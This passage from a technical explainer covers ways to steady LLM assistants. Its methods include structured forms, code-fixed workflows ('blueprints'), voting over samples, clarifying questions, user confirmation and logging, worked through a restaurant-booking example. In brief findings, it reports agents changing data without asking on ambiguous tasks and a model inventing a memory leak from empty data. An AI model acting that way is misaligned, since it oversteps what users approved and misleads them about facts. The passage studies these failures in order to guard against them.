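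Studies that rely on models to write and check paraphrases may therefore overstate prompt sensitivity, because some paraphrases change the meaning of the request and a different output is then correct. The overstatement is not always large. In the robot tests, the estimated loss in performance from rewording stayed within its original margin of error when the researchers counted only the paraphrases judged equivalent.

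*LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) compares individual translations by Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows one group of three sentences with the same meaning. The assisted version adds similar examples to the prompt, enforces the grammar during generation and lets the model correct formulas that the software cannot read.

| Sentence | Plain prompt | Assisted version |
|---|---|---|
| Every message is eventually delivered | Wrong: deliveries never stop happening | Correct |
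| No message is left undelivered | Wrong: a different formula | Wrong: "delivered" is true at every moment |
| Every message will sooner or later be delivered | Wrong: deliveries never stop happening | Correct |

With each version, two of the three sentences produced matching formulas, so a consistency test would rate the versions equally. But those formulas were wrong with the plain prompt and right with the assisted version. The assisted version still failed on the double negative, although its output was a valid formula. Three sentences are too few to establish a general rate.

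Rewording can also help. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) had models translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's translations compiled 37.5% of the time from the original statements and 47.2% of the time from a Claude model's paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini's translations compiled slightly less often from paraphrases. A translation that compiles may still have the wrong meaning.

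A formal language does not make repeated outputs identical either. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 software requirements five times each. Two runs on the same requirement gave the same formula 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was the least consistent but the most accurate, with 83% of its formulas correct. Some of its formulas had the same meaning but different structures, and the consistency score counted these as disagreements. Temporal logic allows many ways to write one statement, so it removes less variation than a form with one field for each choice.

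Other differences were real errors. One requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models often left out half of this rule. A form with separate fields for the two groups would at least make the missing half visible.

Bayat and colleagues' system also uses fixed rules to translate each formula back into English, which it shows to the user. Because the translation depends only on the formula, it describes what the software will do. A model's own explanation might instead describe what the user asked for and so hide an error in the formula.

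### A form for the restaurant, and its limits

For the booking request, an intermediate representation might look like this:

```
{"action": "book", "guests": 2, "time": "19:00",
 "weekday": "friday", "qualifier": "next"}
```

The qualifier can be "this", "next" or "none", and ordinary code works out the date. If the restaurant's rule is that "next" means the following calendar week, the code returns 18 December. The model copies a word from the request instead of choosing between two nearly tied dates, which should give it a much wider margin. "Reserve a table for 2 next Friday at 7" would probably give the same form. The calendar function also prevents arithmetic mistakes like the one GPT-4 made with its reminder.

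A rule in the prompt only makes the model very likely to choose the 18th, whereas a rule in code applies every time the field is set to "next". The model can still fill in the field wrongly, and it still has to infer that "seven" means 19:00.

The form's main drawback is that it can express only what its developer anticipated. Some British customers say "Friday week", meaning a week after the coming Friday, and the three qualifiers don't cover this. If the model picks "none", the code will probably book the 11th, and the form won't show that the customer said anything unusual. The developer can extend the form, but this takes work and can bring back some of the variation. Suppose the restaurant adds a date field for customers who ask for "Friday the 18th". The model can then fill in that field for "next Friday" as well, which means it is again choosing between the 11th and the 18th.

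It helps to give the model a way to report that a request does not fit. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning assistant that sorts each question into one of six types and identifies the goals it refers to. If no type fits, the model replies directly. The assistant identified both the type and the goals correctly for 91 of 100 sampled questions. Accuracy might have been lower on free-text questions alone, because users picked 62% of all their questions from on-screen suggestions.

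Another group in the same study used a menu of fixed questions with no language model. They averaged 20.5 on the planning task and those who used the assistant averaged 20.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users rated the assistant as more helpful, however. When a form has only a few options, a menu may be a reasonable alternative, and it has no prompt sensitivity.

The other drawback is that when the model misreads a request, the code carries out the misreading exactly. In another test, Bayat and colleagues used their system to control a simulated vehicle. Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48.4% of the instructions into formulas correctly. Of the correct translations that the software supported, 97.3% led to a working controller, and all of those controllers did what their formulas required. Nothing in the software would stop it from satisfying a wrong formula just as exactly.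 Similarly, the restaurant's calendar function would book the 18th for every customer who says "next Friday" and means the 11th, unless the assistant asks them to confirm.

In code analysis, a misreading can produce a falsely reassuring result. Java also has a standard database function called `executeQuery`. If `processOrder` uses that function and the form contains `execute`, a search for the exact name finds no path, and the user may conclude that no input reaches the database. Showing the completed form next to the empty result would let a programmer see which name the chatbot searched for and correct it.

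## Workflows fixed in code, and checks before an action

The calendar function in the restaurant's form takes one decision away from the model. Developers can go further and use ordinary code to set the order of all the steps, from reading the request to making the booking. The model can still misread "next Friday", so a designer may also want to have its reading checked before the booking is made.

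### A procedure written as code

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, describe a system from Alibaba in which an expert's procedure becomes a program, called a *blueprint*. The program calls the model only at set points. A blueprint for the restaurant might look like this:

```
form = ask_model(message, BookingForm)
date = resolve_date(form, today)
if not table_free(date, form.time, form.guests):
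    return offer_other_times(date)
if not customer_confirms(date, form.time, form.guests):
    return ask_for_date()
book_table(date, form.time, form.guests)
```

Only the first line uses the model. The program always asks for confirmation before booking, whereas an agent with the same functions might ask first on one run and book first on the next.

Developers write the blueprint with a library of functions for calling models, searching documents and running tools. A control layer keeps the conversation history, and an executor runs the program in an isolated environment with limits on processing time and memory. Developers can also attach conditions that must hold before or after a step. If a condition fails, the program stops and reports the step where it failed.

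Qiu and colleagues' claim that the model never decides the workflow's path is only partly true, because a blueprint can branch on what the model returns. If the restaurant's form had an "action" field with the values "book" and "cancel", a misreading by the model would still send the program down the wrong branch, although the code guarantees that each branch runs as written.

### A Java server that runs out of memory

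One of Alibaba's blueprints diagnoses servers whose Java programs have run out of memory. Engineers used to do this by hand, using a written procedure. The blueprint has 332 lines and follows the same steps:

| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| Find the server that raised the alert | Code |
| Check that it no longer receives users' requests, and stop if it does | Code |
| Save a copy of the program's memory | Code |
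| Analyse the copy and the server's logs in parallel, then compare the findings | Code |
| Look for similar past incidents | Code |
| Explain the probable cause | Model |
| Suggest a fix | Model |
| Review the draft report | Engineer |

In one incident, the code detected a store of 1.94 million session records taking up 1.8 gigabytes. The model's explanation was that a database change had reset the records' expiry time to zero, which turned off their deletion.

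The second step matters most for safety. Copying the memory pauses the program, which users notice if the server is still handling their requests. Users noticed such pauses about six times a quarter before Qiu and colleagues added the check, and not at all afterwards. The time from alert to reviewed draft fell from about 30 minutes to five. These are internal figures, not results from a controlled experiment, but the safety gain is easy to explain because the code will not copy the memory until the server is out of use.

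Conditions also stop the model from explaining data that does not exist. When the researchers removed the check on the comparison step, the model received an empty result and invented a memory leak.

### Benchmark results

The first version of the study used τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the blueprint system completed 77.0% of retail tasks and 56.0% of airline tasks, compared with 69.2% and 46.0% when the same model called tools directly. Qiu and colleagues report an average gain of 10.1 points, but the average of these two gains is 8.9.

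They attribute most of the gain to a step that checks each proposed action against the rules. Their evidence is a test that adds the system's parts one at a time, supposedly using Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. But the first two sets of scores are identical to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet in the main results, so some of the gain may come from switching to a better model.

A later revision of the study uses TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under constraints. The blueprint system produced an acceptable plan for only 35.56% of tasks, but ATLAS, a system of several cooperating agents, did so for 18.00% with the same underlying model. A further comparison tested whether the gain came from enforcing rules in code or only from spelling them out in more detail. The system scored 37.20% with enforcement and 24.50% without it, which is better evidence for the design than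 the τ-bench results.

The advantage depends on how predictable the task is. In the simulated household ALFWorld, where a few fixed sequences of actions cover most tasks, the blueprint system completed 130 of 134 tasks (97.0%) with one attempt at each. The best rival completed 95.5% with up to three attempts per task. On 30 simulated science experiments, the blueprint system solved 17 and an ordinary agent solved 13. Both failed at growing plants and at genetics, where the agent has to discover what to do.

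### What a fixed procedure gives up

Like the form, a blueprint handles only what its author anticipated. Alibaba's blueprint for crashes in an Android app has no procedure for one type of crash, so it stops and reports the gap. The restaurant's program would likewise need a new branch to handle "next Friday, or Saturday if my sister can come", whereas an agent could hold a table on one day and ask about the other. Qiu and colleagues recommend ordinary agents for open-ended or fast-changing work.

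Someone also has to write the program, though models can help. Of 53 workflows that people at Alibaba wrote with the help of agents, more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules that no program could have followed.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a program once, then tests and reuses it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a correct program for 96% of 400 function-calling tasks. Writing a program used about 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly used 552 per request, so the program saved tokens after about 17 uses. The programs always gave the same output when rerun, while direct calls at temperature zero did so 95% of the time.

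The saving is largest when the input is already structured. On 5,680 scanned invoices, a program based on text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. A program that called the model just to read each field reached 80.0%, the same as using the model for everything. A customer's sentence is more like a scanned invoice than structured input, so the restaurant would still need a model to read it.

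### Voting on each field

One way to steady that reading is to ask the model several times and take the most common value in each field. Suppose that each of five independent samples gives the intended date with probability $p$, and that there is only one other date. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

| Chance that one sample is right | Exactly three right | Exactly four right | All five right | Majority right |
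|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 31% | 36% | 17% | 84% |
| 0.52 | 32% | 18% | 4% | 54% |
| 0.40 | 23% | 8% | 1% | 32% |

Voting over five samples raises a probability of 70% to 84% but lowers one of 40% to 32%. The middle row uses the probability of 11 December when the schema allows only 11 and 18 December. In that case, voting barely helps a customer who means the 11th and slightly hurts one who means the 18th.

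The calculation also assumes that the model's errors are independent across samples, which may be unrealistic for an ambiguous phrase. If the model always chooses the 11th and 70% of customers mean the 11th, it is still right 70% of the time, but voting doesn't improve its accuracy because all five samples agree for every customer.

Voting can work even when the model is right less than half the time, if the wrong answers are scattered, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread evenly over six dates, the most common of five answers is right about 60% of the time, with ties broken at random. This doesn't help with "next Friday", because the phrase has one main alternative reading.

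*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting across several samples can lower accuracy on individual questions, although the guide also says that accuracy rises steadily with more samples. Two small models answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions.

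As with agents' repeated runs, agreement between samples was a poor guide to correctness. On the questions where the samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Larger models answering easier requests should do better.

Software should put values into one format before it counts them, so that "7pm" and "19:00" count as the same vote. Voting on fields separately can also produce a booking that no sample proposed:

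| | Date | Time | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 11 December | 19:00 | Patio |
| Sample 2 | 11 December | 20:00 | Garden room |
| Sample 3 | 18 December | 19:00 | Garden room |
| Majority | 11 December | 19:00 | Garden room |

If the garden room is free on the 11th only from eight, the combined booking fails even though the second sample could have been booked. Choosing the complete sample closest to the majority is safer. In a tool-use test in *Sherlock* (2025), a specialised judging model reached 71.4% accuracy when it selected an existing answer and 39.7% when it wrote a merged one. A general-purpose model was better at merging, so part of the gap comes from the judge.

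Five samples use about five times as many output tokens as one, though they can run at the same time. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) uses only two calls, with different prompts. The first prompt requests a value for each field, and the second requests a list of the values in the document. If only the first call returns a number of guests, for example, the model may have invented it to fill the form. Repeating the first call might not reveal the error, because the model could invent the same number every time.

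### Asking when samples disagree

Instead of outvoting the minority, software can treat disagreement as a reason to ask the customer. Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, do this for files that describe a company's cloud servers. The model writes ten candidate descriptions, and ordinary code finds where they differ. If a share $q$ of the candidates has a given feature, the code scores that difference by its entropy,

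$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

An even split scores 1, and a nine-to-one split scores about 0.47. If five of ten candidates have the 11th as the date and five have the 18th, but only one has eight o'clock as the time, the first question should be about the date. The model writes a yes-or-no question about the chosen difference, and the code discards the candidates that the answer rules out.

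In a test with 300 vague requests, Claude Opus 4.6 could ask five questions per request. The resulting designs scored 64.69 out of 100 for structure, compared with 57.67 for the best alternative. On a stricter measure of exact settings, the score rose only from 30.07 to 32.31. Another model played the user and answered from the correct design, so the test did not include users who misunderstand questions or lose patience.

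A simpler version of the method did not work for database queries. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.8 ask questions freely, then had it write a second query independently and ask more questions if the two queries disagreed. Compared with free questioning alone, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 74.9% on one set of tasks but fell on the other two, from 67.1% to 61.3% and from 73.4% to 72.1%.

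Two samples often agree even when the model's answers vary. If the model chooses the 18th in 10% of samples and the other date in the rest, two samples will disagree in 18% of cases, while ten samples will include both dates in about 65%. Sampling can't reveal a reading that the model never produces.

Asking more questions improves accuracy, but many of the questions are wasted. When Li, Gong and colleagues told the model to ask ten questions instead of two, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 88.9%. It asked 9.5 on average, of which 2.9 were about unimportant details and 1.8 had no answer in the task. A customer booking a table is unlikely to put up with that. The researchers' method keeps a list of planned questions outside the model and blocks the final query until the model has asked or deliberately dropped each one. On the same tasks, it reached 81.3% accuracy with an average of 4.2 questions.

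Prompts give only coarse control over how often a model asks clarifying questions. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a prompt that encouraged questions also produced many needless ones, and a cautious prompt suppressed some that were needed. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) offers a more selective rule for databases, which is to run the query for each interpretation and ask the user only if the results differ. For example, if a user asks whether a restaurant is open "next Friday", which could mean either of two dates, and it is open on both, the assistant can answer without asking which one, but it always needs the exact date to make a booking.

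### Showing the customer the date

An assistant can also confirm its interpretation of a request before it acts: "Friday 11 December at 19:00, for two people. Shall I book it?" This can catch an error that appears in every sample, because the customer knows which Friday they meant. It adds one message to each booking.

The code should require the user's reply before an agent acts. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents given ambiguous tasks that called for a question changed data without asking first in 192 of 495 runs (38.8%). On clear tasks, they asked needlessly in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs, depending on the model. In the restaurant's blueprint, `book_table` cannot run until the customer has replied.

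Confirmation works only if people read what they approve. Suppose the assistant gets the date wrong in 10% of bookings. If customers notice four out of five wrong dates, 2% of bookings are still wrong, but if they notice only one in five, 8% are.

Alibaba's engineers accepted about 60% of the draft reports on memory failures unchanged and another 30% after a minor edit. Review can be quick, as in the incident with the session records, where it took 75 seconds. But the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many of the accepted diagnoses were wrong.

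A designer can make careless approval harder. A question like "The 11th or the 18th?" has no default answer, so the customer has to think about the date. For longer forms, *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) scores each field from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be right, so a reviewer can start with the doubtful ones. The reviewer may then skip a wrong field that has a high score.

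The timing of a check also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment comparing one confirmation at the end of a task with confirmations along the way. In a long task, an early check prevents wasted work. For example, an assistant planning an evening should confirm the date before it looks for theatre tickets and a taxi.

### Reusing a confirmed reading

Once a customer has confirmed what "next Friday" means, the assistant can store the answer and avoid asking again. It should store the rule, such as "for this customer, 'next' means the following calendar week", because a stored date such as "next Friday = 18 December" is out of date within weeks.

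The software also has to determine when a stored reading applies. If it requires an exact match, it won't find one for a reworded request such as "reserve a table for 2 next Friday at 7" and will call the model again. If it accepts similar sentences, it may treat "this Friday" as "next Friday". A form with a field for the word "next" avoids both problems, because the rule applies to that field rather than to the whole sentence.

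Some code-writing systems ask the user which of two behaviours is right and then discard the answer. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) proposes keeping such choices as records that software can run. For the restaurant, the record could be a test requiring that "next Friday", said on Monday 7 December, means 18 December for this customer. If a later change to the code gives 11 December instead, the test fails before the customer notices.

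However, a mistake in stored code repeats every time the code runs. In the *Compiled AI* experiment, 16 of the 400 programs gave wrong results. All 16 ran without raising an error, and Trooskens and colleagues caught them only by comparing their output with known answers.

In the paper's own example, a specification for approving a weight-loss drug requires the program to check that the patient's body mass index is between 10 and 100, but the published program checks a blood sugar value instead. The listing may be abridged. If the program ran as printed and the model misread an index of 27.0 as 270, the program would approve a patient whose earlier treatment had failed, even though the patient's true index was below the minimum of 30.

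A customer who taps "yes" without reading can store a wrong rule in the same way. The assistant should therefore keep showing the calendar date and let the customer change the rule. One advantage of repetition is that a developer can reproduce a stored error and find every booking it affected.

### What to log

A model's misreading may never happen again, so the developer needs a record from the time. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging every stage of an agent's run, because the final answer often hides where the variation entered. The checks described here add a few items:

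| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The full context, including instructions, tool list, date and stored notes | Whether two runs really had the same input |
| Model version, settings and any seed | Whether the provider or the developer changed something |
| Every raw output, including samples that lost a vote | Whether the dates were nearly tied |
| The parsed call, and the call that the booking software received | Whether other software changed the request |
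| Results of tools and checks, including retries | Which tables were free at the time |
| The confirmation as the customer saw it, and the reply | Whether the customer approved the wrong date |
| The version of the code and any stored rule it used | Which other bookings have the same error |

With these records, a developer can replay most of a failure without calling the model. The program uses the recorded model output and tool results instead of live ones, and follows the same path as before. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed alone is not enough, because it cannot keep a database unchanged.

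The developer can estimate how often the error occurs by sending the recorded context to the model 100 times and counting the wrong dates. If the error rate is 1%, there is about a 37% chance that all 100 reruns will be right, so a clean result does not mean that the customer was mistaken. The logs contain names, phone numbers and private messages, so the restaurant has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.
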